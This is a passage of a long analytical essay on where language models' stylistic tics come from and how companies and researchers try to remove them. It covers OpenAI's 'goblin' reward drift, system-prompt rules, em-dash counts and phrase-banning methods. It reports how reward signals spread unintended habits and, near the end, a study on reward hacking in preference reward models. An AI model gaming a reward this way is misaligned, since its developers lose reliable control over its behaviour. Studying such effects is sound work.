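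Formatting can spread in the same way. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), which Juzek and Ward cite, found that even subtle preferences for formatting such as bold type and emoji can substantially change a model's behaviour. A bulleted answer looks organised before anyone reads it. SurfacePrint's higher scores for assistants fit this explanation, but the example answers could explain them equally well, because chatbots wrote many of those answers and used plenty of bullets.

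Training can change a model's style even when the reward doesn't measure style. The last stage of OLMo 3's training rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. Karouzos and colleagues found that in the Think version, this stage made the wording of answers more uniform on nearly every task, though their meaning became slightly more varied.

### The case against blaming preference tuning

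Mahapatra disagrees with most of this, arguing that training a model into an assistant neither creates the house voice nor makes it worse. The paper covers 17 models: the 13 that wrote essays and the four small ones trained on the Pile. For each feature, it divides the model's rate by the rate in a large collection of training text, so a ratio of 1 means no difference, and then averages the ratios. Four of the base models have a matching assistant.

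| Model | Base: average ratio | Assistant: average ratio | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that the later training has no effect. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the assistant's average is more than twice the base model's in three of the four pairs, and the test is too insensitive to detect even a thirteenfold increase.

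The test is weak because one or two rare features dominate the averages. Most of the OLMo assistant's 104.60 comes from Markdown headings, which it used at 2,097 times the rate in its training text. That text contained only about one heading in every 2.4 million words. Headings were about 800 times as common in the Pile, the baseline for most of the other models. Against the Pile, OLMo's ratio for headings would have been about 2.6.

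The average fell in only one of the four pairs, Llama 3.1, and the drop is due to the phrase "delve into". The phrase was so rare in the Pile that its baseline rests on roughly 18 occurrences, and it accounts for more than half of the base model's total. Without it, the base model's average is about 5 and the assistant's is at least 7, so the average rises in this pair as it does in the other three.

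The pairs also can't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the study includes no checkpoints from between fine-tuning and preference tuning. Even a convincing null result would have applied only to the two stages combined. Mistral's base model and assistant come from different releases (0.3 and 0.2), so some of the difference between them may not come from either stage.

Mahapatra's alternative explanation is more persuasive for the high ratios in general. People mostly ask assistants to explain things, and explanatory writing has more lists and more "in conclusion" than the average web page. Once a model has written "1.", it will very likely write "2." All the prompts in the study asked for essays on subjects such as remote work, and a human essay on remote work would also look unusual compared with a collection that includes computer code. The study didn't compare the models'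 essays with human essays on the same subjects, so it is hard to say how much of the excess comes from the genre. But the base models and the assistants got the same topics, so genre alone can't explain the differences between them.

Mahapatra also proposes a remedy in pretraining, which is to penalize the model for being too certain about the next word. By the paper's measure, a small model trained with the strongest penalty had a style closer to human text than any commercial model tested. But the penalty also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, from 48 to 787. The more human style is of little use because the model had largely lost the ability to predict English.

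### What open models can settle

Outsiders can count a stylistic tic before and after each training stage only in open models with published checkpoints. They can establish that a closed model overuses contrasts, for example, but not at which stage it began doing so. If an open model's training data is also public, they can check whether the tic was in the example answers. OLMo 3 comes close to a controlled experiment, because two versions went through the same stages with different data and their outputs lost variety at different points.

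But open models often learn from closed ones. When fine-tuning brings GPT-4's phrasing into OLMo, the checkpoints show how the voice was passed on but not how GPT-4 acquired it. The earliest chatbots had few others to learn from, so their habits must have come mainly from pretraining data, from people who wrote example answers, or from raters. Juzek and Ward's experiments therefore remain relevant, even if fine-tuning turns out to matter more in today's open models.

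Some habits may not appear in open models. *Not X, but When* tracked the Mandarin version of the "not X, but Y" contrast through 12 checkpoints from five open model families, all with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The checkpoints included base models, fine-tuned models and two preference-tuned models. Human writers used the construction 0.942 times per 10,000 characters, and commercial models used it between 2.38 and 8.68 times. Ten of the 12 open checkpoints used it fewer than 0.5 times, and the highest rate was 1.41.

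None of the open models had the tic nearly as strongly as the commercial models, so no stage of their training produced it at that strength. The commercial models may have it because of their size, different example answers or raters with different tastes. Only the companies have the checkpoints that could settle this, just as only OpenAI has the checkpoints for the models that began using creature metaphors often.

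## The tone that companies specify

Outsiders can't inspect the training checkpoints of ChatGPT or Claude, but they can read much of what OpenAI and Anthropic ask these models to do. Both companies ask for warmth and leave most details of the prose to training.

### Why context can change the tone but not the facts

OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to change a text beyond what the user asked. It also ranks instructions, so that a model can decide which to follow when two conflict. The version OpenAI published in October 2025 has five levels of authority.

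| Level | What belongs there | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Bans on contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm | Nothing |
| System | Rules that vary with the product or the user's age | Root rules and OpenAI's own system messages |
| Developer | Instructions from a company that builds an app on the model | Root and system rules |
| User | Requests from the person in the chat, and defaults such as truthfulness | Higher levels, and for the defaults an explicit instruction |
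| Guideline | Defaults such as tone | Any of the above, or context alone |

In OpenAI's example of a guideline, a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate. The request implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing, because a realistic pirate would swear. OpenAI prefers to make as many of its instructions as possible guidelines to avoid being paternalistic.

Truthfulness and objectivity are one level higher. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes them as anchors for trust, which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

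The distinction makes sense because people notice mistakes in tone much more easily than mistakes in fact. Someone who writes to ChatGPT in lower case with three jokes probably wants a relaxed answer. If they don't, they will notice the wrong tone at once and can say so. Someone who writes as if NASA faked the Moon landings may want agreement just as much, but if the model went along with the claim, they couldn't tell that it was only matching their view. A novelist who needs a monologue for a character with that belief can still ask for one.

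In practice, tone is harder to separate from fact. The phrase "underscoring a deep commitment" in the library notice affects the tone, but it also makes a claim about the council's motives, and the only evidence for that claim is a grant of £40,000. A model that adds such phrases because they sound warm is changing the facts to follow a guideline, which OpenAI's ranking doesn't allow.

The ranking also implies that a model should readily change its default tone to suit the context. A request for a notice about library hours already supplies some context, and a model that also has to be told not to sound momentous has arguably misread it. Reinhart and colleagues gave GPT-4o a much stronger cue by explicitly asking it to match an author's style, and it still overused participial clauses. GPT-4o is older than this version of the Spec, so the result is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's current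 models follow the Spec.

### OpenAI's shrinking style guide

OpenAI used to publish more guidance on tone than it does now. The February 2025 version of its Model Spec had a section called "Be approachable" on the default conversational style, which OpenAI summed up as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". Another section, "Use appropriate style", covered formatting and delivery, including bullet points, code snippets and spoken answers.

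Nobody could enforce "warm" the way a copy editor enforces the serial comma, because two raters could both take it seriously and choose opposite answers. One might prefer an answer that opens with sympathy, while the other might prefer one that helps a worried person sooner. How the finished model expresses warmth will depend on the example answers and on which kind of rater is more common.

The Spec has changed several times since. For instance, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users aged 13 to 17. The biggest change for style came on 29 October 2026, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presented a version that groups its guidance under five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and transparent, support people's agency, and act with care. *OpenAI rewrites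 its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this version also drops most of the style rules.

Of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec, care is the closest to tone. It includes following the relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also added a subsection on how a model should use context, including the conversation and its memories of the user, to work out what the person prefers. So the model now has fewer written rules and has to infer a suitable tone from the situation.

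OpenAI may have removed some of its style rules because newer models no longer needed them, so the removals don't show that it stopped wanting warmth. In its March 2026 account, OpenAI described a rule that became unnecessary in this way. A section on being clear and direct had advised earlier models to show their work before answering a difficult calculation, and newer models learned to do this on their own during reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

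But the change makes it harder to hold the company to account for its models' prose. OpenAI argues that publishing the Spec helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature, because it sets a clear target. Users who find ChatGPT gushing could once compare its prose with a section on style, but now they have much less to compare it with. OpenAI's staff can judge more easily, because they also run separate tests of personality and style.

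### Sample answers

OpenAI illustrates the Spec with short sample exchanges, usually with one compliant answer and one violation. Each sample is meant to clarify a distinction, but OpenAI says it should also demonstrate "the desired style of response". The samples are therefore about the closest thing to an official example of ChatGPT's prose.

In one sample, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer starts by saying that this takes careful planning because of the industry's "heavy regulation, competitive market, and unique challenges". The third item in this tricolon is weak, since every industry has challenges. The answer then announces the plan with "Here's a structured business plan to guide you". The user would lose very little if both sentences were cut.

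The answer marked as a violation also begins with the difficulty of the project, a "complex endeavor", and announces that ethical questions come next. OpenAI rejects this answer because the user would have to justify the business first. Both answers contain an announcing sentence, so the pair can't show that OpenAI recommends such sentences. It suggests only that nobody at OpenAI disliked them enough to remove them.

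Anthropic puts sample answers into Claude's system prompt, the text given to the model before every conversation. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the September prompt for the Claude website and mobile apps, has two about copyright. In the first, a parent wants a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude declines to draw Sonic and continues, after a dash, "but I'd love to make your son an original speedster". In the second, someone asks for the cover of *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, and Claude offers to make a new cover with "bold, bright, hand-painted colors" or discuss the design.

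Together these two answers have three em dashes in 137 words, or about 22 per thousand, compared with an average of 3.23 per thousand in Freeburg's human essays. Two of the three dashes are a pair around a single phrase, and if dashes fell at random at the human rate, more than a third of passages this long would contain at least one. Two short samples can show that a habit is present, but they are far too short to estimate how common it is.

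Anthropic also probably didn't mean these answers as models of good prose. The second one contains the sentence "Instead of drawing that here are two things I can do instead", which repeats "instead" and lacks a comma. It then presents the two offers as a numbered list, which is close to the bullet points that the same prompt tells Claude never to use when declining a task. Whoever added the sample was probably thinking about copyright rather than style.

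Samples can affect a model's prose even if nobody chose them for their style. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) reports typing the hedgehog request into Fable 5.1 and getting the sample answer back almost word for word, including the dash, the "I'd love to" and the same supposedly original character, a skateboarding axolotl.

This single trial used the exact request in the prompt, so it doesn't show that the sample changes other answers. Willison wonders whether Claude will now think of axolotls slightly more often, and it is similarly unclear whether the dashes in the samples lead Claude to use more dashes elsewhere. A researcher could test this by removing the dashes from the samples and checking whether Claude uses fewer in answers to unrelated requests.

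Anthropic has run into a related problem with Claude Code, its programming tool. The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* quotes Anthropic's Tariq Shihipar as saying that examples tend to constrain the newest models because the models are "more imaginative than the examples we give" them.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic describes the character it wants in a constitution for Claude, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training. The company hopes that Claude will be curious, warm, direct and sometimes playful. Claude may adapt its tone to the setting or to a request, but its values and personality should stay the same, as an actor's do across different roles. This description leaves Claude's prose style almost entirely open, since many warm, direct people never use phrases like "underscoring a deep commitment".

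The system prompt is more specific. In it, Anthropic tells Fable 5.1 to use a warm tone, treat people kindly and avoid negative assumptions about their judgement or abilities, while still being willing to push back. The model shouldn't swear unless the user asks for it or swears a lot. It may explain things with examples, thought experiments or metaphors.

Anthropic also tells Claude to keep its answers "focused, brief, and concise", keep caveats short, and give only a high-level summary when someone asks for an explanation, unless they want more. Willison points out that this passage is new in Fable 5.1. A little further on in the prompt, Anthropic warns that clichés typically add nothing and sets a stricter rule, that every word should "mean something different and additive". "Brief" and "concise" arguably break that rule, because they mean nearly the same thing.

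If Claude applied these rules to the library notice, it would have to cut "access, connection, and community" and the last three sentences. But Anthropic wrote the rules mainly for Claude's replies to the user. Claude could answer a librarian in one short, friendly sentence and then attach a notice about belonging. Researchers have mostly measured the house voice in essays, stories and abstracts, which are more like the notice than the reply. So a company's instructions on conversation could work completely, and its model could still write like the library notice.

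The rules about lists show how much a company can adjust from one model to the next. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) compares the old and new versions.

| Situation | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| In general | Lists only if the user asks or they are essential for clarity | Lists if the user asks or they help with clarity |
| Reports and explanations | Prose without lists unless the user asks | No separate rule |
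| Friendly or emotional chats | No separate rule, but prose in typical conversation | No formatting, because it can feel too formal |
| Refusals | No bullet points | No bullet points |

Breunig thinks Fable 5 and Opus 5 are terrible writers, and complains that they "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets". The models compress curt points into dense paragraphs. Breunig blames this partly on the old prompt, which discouraged bullets without giving a reason.

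This is plausible, since a model that has learned to answer in fragments doesn't learn to connect them just because it can't use bullets. But the prompt probably isn't the whole cause. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide for developers, lists "Prose runs long and dense" among the things they may notice. Developers who build products on Claude write their own system prompts and don't get the Claude website's. If the prose is dense there too, training must be part of the cause. The comparison isn't exact, because the guide is about Fable 5.1, which already has the looser rules on the website, and some developers may have written similar rules.

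The same guide includes a prompt for developers who want Claude to report more often during long tasks. The prompt includes the instruction to "close with a short recap that stands on its own", covering what Claude found, what it did and what comes next. Readers complain about closing recaps, but Anthropic has a good reason to request one here, because some users will read only the last message after the model has worked for an hour. A four-sentence library notice doesn't need a recap, but if training rewards recaps in long tasks, the model may also add them to short texts.

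### What a missing instruction means

Anthropic may remove an instruction from a prompt because it has stopped caring about it or because the model no longer needs it. Breunig followed the instructions for four versions of Claude Opus, from 4.6 to 5, and several came and went, including those against emoji and lists. According to Breunig, Anthropic trains a new model to avoid the problem and then deletes the instruction, but some problems come back. This would explain why some instructions return after a version or two, including those about particular words Claude should avoid, but an outsider can't confirm it from the prompts alone.

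Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests reading system prompts as lists of what the model used to do before it was told not to. By that logic, the new instruction to be brief means that Claude was too wordy without it. This reading works less well for warmth, which the constitution also asks for and which may be in the prompt simply because Anthropic wants it.

The published prompt isn't complete either. Willison asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations and got detailed rules that aren't in the published text. According to Claude, Anthropic adds further blocks of instructions for tools and other features. A model's account of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one explains where the extra rules came from. Some of those blocks could affect style, for example by specifying how Claude should write files.

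Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and published a prompt for it the same day. The prompt has 31,881 characters, according to *Claude新旗舰刚发，95万字绝密提示词被扒光了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models clearer than their predecessors, which suggests that the company also works on style in training. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* tells developers to use the prompt to change the length and tone of replies, because the setting for how hard the model thinks barely affects length.

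Other developers have published less. In 2025, Meta suggested a system prompt for its Llama 4 models with an instruction to be "companionable and confident", and xAI began publishing the prompts for its chatbot Grok. These prompts are short compared with OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents. Google and the large Chinese developers don't seem to have published a comparable account of how their models should sound.

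### Settings for users

Users can also choose a tone. In November 2025 OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's menu of styles to eight: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. In December it added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. Users can set each control to more, less or default.

Claude has had a style menu since 2024. The first presets were Concise, Explanatory and Formal, plus a Normal setting. Users could also have Claude derive a style from a sample of their writing. The Fable 5.1 prompt mentions the style feature and a separate place for personal preferences on tone and formatting.

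OpenAI's levels of authority limit such settings. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI promised that customisation in ChatGPT would never override anything above the guideline level. ChatGPT may therefore make more jokes at the user's expense when set to Cynical than when set to Friendly, but its factual answers have to stay the same.

The default option, first on the menu, has a style just as the other seven do, though its name can make it sound neutral. A control that runs from less warm to more warm has to start at some level of warmth. The menu doesn't show whether OpenAI's staff chose that level deliberately or kept whatever training produced and named it the default.

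Once users can adjust the style, however, keeping the existing default is a decision. The people who added a setting for less enthusiasm presumably knew that some users found the model too enthusiastic, and they still had to choose a default for everyone else. That choice matters because a user who never opens the menu hasn't expressed a preference for the default style and may not know there are others.

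The argument applies to only part of the default style. ChatGPT has a control for emoji but none for tricolons or for contrasts that correct a view nobody held. Users can ban these in their own instructions, but only if they have noticed them and can describe them. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI ever had to decide how often the default style should use participial clauses.

An easy way to test how much the presets affect ChatGPT's prose would be to send it the same hundred requests under each one and count the usual features. If Friendly and Efficient differed in emoji and length but used participial clauses at the same rate, the presets would be changing the conversational manner but not the underlying prose. They may well change the prose too, since in Milička and colleagues' test a long system prompt was enough to move GPT-3.5's prose towards GPT-4's.

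## Habits that companies did not want

OpenAI gave ChatGPT a "Nerdy" style for people who wanted more playful answers, and it rewarded its models for nerdiness during training. The models then began to mention goblins, even to people who had never chosen that style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) uses internal training records to trace the habit from the reward to the finished models.

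### From a playful style to goblins

The first clear sign came in November 2025. Users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Since the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look especially alarming at the time because both words were still rare.

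GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures more often still, and this time OpenAI noticed that they clustered in Nerdy answers. The system prompt for that style told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT answers but contained 66.7% of the goblins. To compare the two rates, divide each group's share of the goblins by its share of the answers:

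(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) = 26.7 ÷ 0.342 ≈ 78

On average, then, a Nerdy answer contained about 78 times as many goblins as an answer in any other style.

That doesn't show that training caused the habit. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may ask more questions about fantasy games, and the prompt itself encourages odd metaphors. So OpenAI had Codex, its coding agent, go through answers that models had written during reinforcement learning and compare those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality favoured the answers with those words. Because the tasks were the same, users' hobbies can't explain the difference.

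OpenAI doesn't give the size of this advantage or the number of datasets, but there must have been at least 21, because no fraction with a smaller denominator rounds to 76.2%. If the reward had no overall bias for or against creatures, 16 or more of 21 independent datasets would have shown an advantage for them only about 1.3% of the time.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet as creature mentions rose during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, and nothing in reinforcement learning guarantees that a change stays in the setting that earned the reward. OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

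1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word.

The fourth step makes the habit hard to remove, because once example answers mention goblins, the next model learns to mention them too, even if no one still rewards nerdiness.

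OpenAI retired the Nerdy style in mid-March 2026. By the arithmetic above, moving all its users to other styles would have removed about two-thirds of the mentions of goblins. The rest were in ordinary answers, so OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the training data for creature words. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

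These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5 because OpenAI had started training it before finding the cause. Many of its fine-tuning examples contained goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy style, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that style.

OpenAI's staff noticed the model's habit of mentioning goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and they added an instruction to the prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant. The instruction became public when OpenAI posted the prompt on GitHub, where it appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*. OpenAI has since published a command that removes the instruction.

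### What the goblins prove

OpenAI deliberately trained its models to be playful by writing a prompt for that style and rewarding them for following it, but it did not intend their habit of mentioning goblins. A company that cultivates a style on purpose can therefore also produce habits it did not intend.

The evidence that the tic spread from the Nerdy style to other answers is weaker than the evidence about the reward. Mentions of creatures would also have risen in both kinds of answer if something else in training had favoured them in all answers. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to train the same model twice, with and without the Nerdy reward, and its account describes no such test. OpenAI also changed the reward and the training data together, so a later model with fewer goblins wouldn't show which change had worked.

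The case also doesn't show that other tics arose in the same way. Other companies never used OpenAI's Nerdy reward, yet their models also produce contrasts and participial clauses. "Underscore" isn't playful, so a different reward may have favoured it, but evidence from open models suggests it may equally have come from example answers.

Mentions of goblins were also unusually easy to trace, because two-thirds of them were in 2.5% of the answers. A habit that appears evenly in every style would not give investigators that clue. OpenAI counted the mentions only because one researcher had noticed a few. Readers rarely complain about participial clauses by name, so a similar check could easily omit these clauses.

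### Telling a model to stop

An instruction should be enough to change a default. Some of a model's mannerisms persist after it is told to drop them, or come back in another form, and it is useful to reserve the word "habits" for these.

ChatGPT's em dashes were once an unwanted habit. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports that the chatbot used to ignore requests to leave them out. On 14 November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would obey if users put the request in their custom instructions, a setting that applies to all their chats. He called this a "small-but-happy win". Digital Trends warned that the same request typed into a chat might still fail.

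Models differ a great deal in how well they follow such a request. In early 2026, Freeburg asked four of them for essays under three conditions, without a system prompt. The table shows the number of em dashes per thousand words.

| Model | No restriction | "No Markdown" | "No Markdown" and "no em dashes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.51 | 8.20 | 3.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.46 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
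| DeepSeek V3 | 8.66 | 4.75 | 1.57 |

Under the ban, GPT-4.1 used two-thirds fewer dashes, but still more than the average of 3.23 in Freeburg's human essays, which were written without a ban. In essays of about 5,000 words, it still used 6.97. Claude Opus 4.6 used nearly as many dashes as DeepSeek V3 without the ban, and none with it. The unrestricted counts could not have shown that the dash was a habit in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 but only a default in Opus 4.6, which an instruction could turn off.

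GPT-5.4 also followed the instruction to avoid dashes, but it used few by default. A lower default affects every user, whereas the compliance Altman announced helps only people who know they can ask.

OpenAI has since changed other defaults. In May 2026 it made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT. The model uses fewer gratuitous emoji, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). The Decoder reported that an update to the model was meant to reduce long bulleted lists. In September OpenAI published a note on stock terminology and awkward phrasing in GPT-6 Sol and Luna. In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the note offers goals and selected before-and-after examples, which don't show how often the phrases still occur.

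### The words Claude should avoid

In its September 2026 prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic also tells the model to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic explains that Claude is honest by default and can make its point directly, and that these words "come off as disingenuous".

The explanation works well for "honestly", because a person who labels one answer as honest casts some doubt on the others. It works less well for "straightforward", because that word usually describes a task. Calling a fix straightforward can annoy people if it takes hours, but it isn't a claim to sincerity.

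According to Willison, the new line responds to a common complaint about Claude's style. Breunig calls it a "hot fix", a quick patch for a problem that was either hard to train out or reported too late. Either way, the tendency is still in the weights, so developers who use Fable 5.1 without Anthropic's prompt would presumably see those words more often than users of the Claude app do.

A short list of banned words also leaves plenty of substitutes. The library notice in the introduction contains "a genuinely welcoming space" and "a truly meaningful difference", and a model could obey the rule by writing "truly" both times. Wu and colleagues say more generally that ban lists can change a model's words without changing the judgement behind them. Anthropic's explanation may help, because it applies to "truly" as much as to "genuinely". Counting "truly" in answers with and without the line would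 show whether Claude follows the reason or only the list.

"Genuinely" also has legitimate uses. Later in the same prompt, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge people's bad experiences with crisis services "proportionately and genuinely", where the word distinguishes real sympathy from a stock response. Other companies' models use the word too. In one example, Willison had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna summarise the changes to Claude's prompt, and it wrote that Claude now offers "genuinely unrelated originals" where Anthropic had written only "unrelated".

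### Too many corrections, and too few

The library notice's "This isn't about books. It's about belonging" is an example of what classical rhetoricians called epanorthosis, in which speakers correct what they have just said. Cicero used it against Catiline: "Yet this man lives. Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." Cicero's correction adds the damning fact that Catiline still attends the Senate, whereas the correction in the notice only makes it sound grander.

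Boggia's July 2026 preprint, which supplied the introduction's counts for speeches and informal answers, also covered encyclopedia articles, journalism, argument, fiction and academic abstracts. In those five genres he found no significant difference in how often people and Claude models used contrasts. The excess in speeches came from the larger models. Haiku, the smallest, used about 15 contrasts per ten thousand words, the same as the human speakers, while Sonnet used 37 and Opus 46.

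But his search program makes different mistakes on different kinds of text. When Boggia and a colleague checked an Italian version by hand, 82% of its hits in model text were real corrections, compared with only 17% in human text, where "not" and "but" often just mark an ordinary contrast. If the English version is equally unreliable, the two significant findings change a lot:

| Genre | Humans: counted | Humans: adjusted | Claude: counted | Claude: adjusted |
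|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 2.5 | 33.5 | 27.5 |
| Informal answers | 8.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The excess in speeches would grow from about two times to eleven, and the shortage in informal answers would nearly disappear. This adjustment is rough because it applies Italian error rates to English, ignores the corrections that the program missed, and uses a figure for models that comes from only 26 passages. Still, it suggests that the evidence for overuse is stronger than the evidence for underuse.

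Boggia then tried several remedies on Italian speeches, advertising and argument. The table gives contrasts per ten thousand words.

| Remedy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction: speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction: argument | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| One-line instruction: advertising | 32.3 | 16.8 |
| Write six drafts and keep the one with the fewest contrasts | 59.9 | 20.9 |
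| Have the model rewrite its draft | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| Preference tuning on 570 pairs | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 797 plain answers | 75.4 | 1.7 |

The instruction told Claude to write affirmatively and avoid denying one thing in order to introduce a bigger one. It had a statistically significant effect on speeches and argument but not on advertising. Boggia observes that it brought the models back to roughly the human rate, which he puts at 14 for speeches and 12 for argument, but this is true only of the average. Sonnet and Opus stopped using this contrast completely and Haiku only halved its use, so none of the three wrote like the human speakers. One sentence was enough to switch off the larger models' default, while Haiku's use of the contrast was at least partly a habit.

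The last two rows come from small adapters, sets of extra weights that developers can attach to a model without altering the original ones. Boggia's first adapter learned from pairs of emphatic and plain answers, using direct preference optimization (DPO). It learned to rank the pairs correctly, but the model's own writing contained more contrasts than before. The second adapter, on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, learned to imitate the plain answers directly and nearly eliminated the contrasts. It also had more data and more trainable weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

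A rate of 1.7 is well below the human rate, and some corrections are useful. Boggia's solution is to adjust the second adapter's strength. At three-quarters strength, the rate for argument was 12.3, almost exactly his figure for human writing, but speeches had already lost all their contrasts at half strength. At quarter strength, the rate in advertising rose from 68.5 to 96.0. He tested each setting on twelve texts per genre, so these figures could easily change in a larger test.

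The second adapter's examples were all plain answers. A simpler method may be to leave contrasts in some of them, at the rate people use contrasts in each genre. This should produce a model that uses contrasts about as often as people do.

Removing the figure doesn't necessarily remove the grandiosity. One of Boggia's examples is "I am not a consultant. I am an architect of change." In his plain version, the speaker works as a consultant "with a focus on organisational change", which is an improvement. But a model could also write "I am an architect of change", and the search program would count that as an equal success. Boggia didn't report systematically checking the content of the altered texts.

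### Training a phrase away

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) tried to remove thousands of phrases at once. They had open models write 2,000 stories each and compared how often words and phrases appeared in the stories and in human text. The name "Elara" was about 85,500 times as common in stories by Google's Gemma 3 12B as in human text. They then banned the most overused items.

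They could enforce the ban while the model was writing. Whenever a banned phrase appeared, their program went back to its first token, made that token less probable and let the model try again. This removed everything on the list, but the backtracking cut writing speed by 69% to 96%. So they used the points where the program backtracked as training data. If a story reached "Once upon a time, Princess" and the model was about to continue with "Elara", the training example contained the opening, the rejected token and several acceptable alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya".

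Their training method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), minimises a sum of three terms:

loss = shortfall of the alternatives + λ₁ × drift of these tokens + λ₂ × drift of all other tokens

The shortfall measures how far the alternatives' scores are from beating the rejected token's score by a set margin. Once an alternative reaches that margin, it stops contributing to the shortfall, so training doesn't keep widening the gap. The drift terms penalise changes from the original model's scores, though the scores of the rejected token and its alternatives can move somewhat without penalty. The two λs set the size of these penalties.

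The table compares FTPO with DPO on Gemma. The untrained model scored 67.8 for writing quality, with GPT-5 as the judge.

| Items banned | FTPO: reduction | FTPO: quality | DPO: reduction | DPO: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 82% | 63.0 |
| 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 81% | 58.2 |
| 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 81% | 54.6 |

FTPO removed more of the phrases than DPO with almost no loss of quality, whereas DPO made the writing clearly worse. FTPO cut the phrases by 89% on Mistral Small. Llama 3.3 70B was more fragile, so the researchers trained only its final layer and got a 66% reduction. A language model judged the quality, and it may share some of the biases that made the phrases common, so a test with human readers would be useful.

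Paech and colleagues warn that telling a model which words to avoid has limited effect and can backfire, because the instruction puts the unwanted words in the model's context. Freeburg's results for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 and Boggia's for the larger Claude models are more encouraging. But those instructions banned only one punctuation mark or one construction, so the results may not carry over to a list of 8,000 phrases.

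The reductions also count only items on the list. A model that can't write "Elara" will choose another likely name, and if it always chooses "Nadia", one overused name has replaced another. Gemma's vocabulary stayed between 95% and 101% as varied as before, which makes a wholesale switch to a few new overused words less likely. A better check would be to compile a new list from the trained model's stories and see which items it overuses most.

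### New habits for old

OpenAI seems to have anticipated this kind of substitution, because its Codex prompt lists six creatures and then adds "other animals or creatures". Breunig saw bullet points return as curt sentences in dense paragraphs. That example is less clear-cut, because a search for bullets would not find them.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that adds penalties while a model is training. For creative writing, the first penalty, added at step 10, targeted characters who exchange lines that sound profound but contradict each other. Another, added at step 15, targeted garbled text, including stray Chinese characters in English sentences. The last, added at step 85, targeted stories that turn something, such as a whole society or toothpaste, into a metaphor for one emotional lesson. The order suggests that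 new mannerisms appeared as the model learned to avoid the old ones, though the habit penalized last may have been present from the start.

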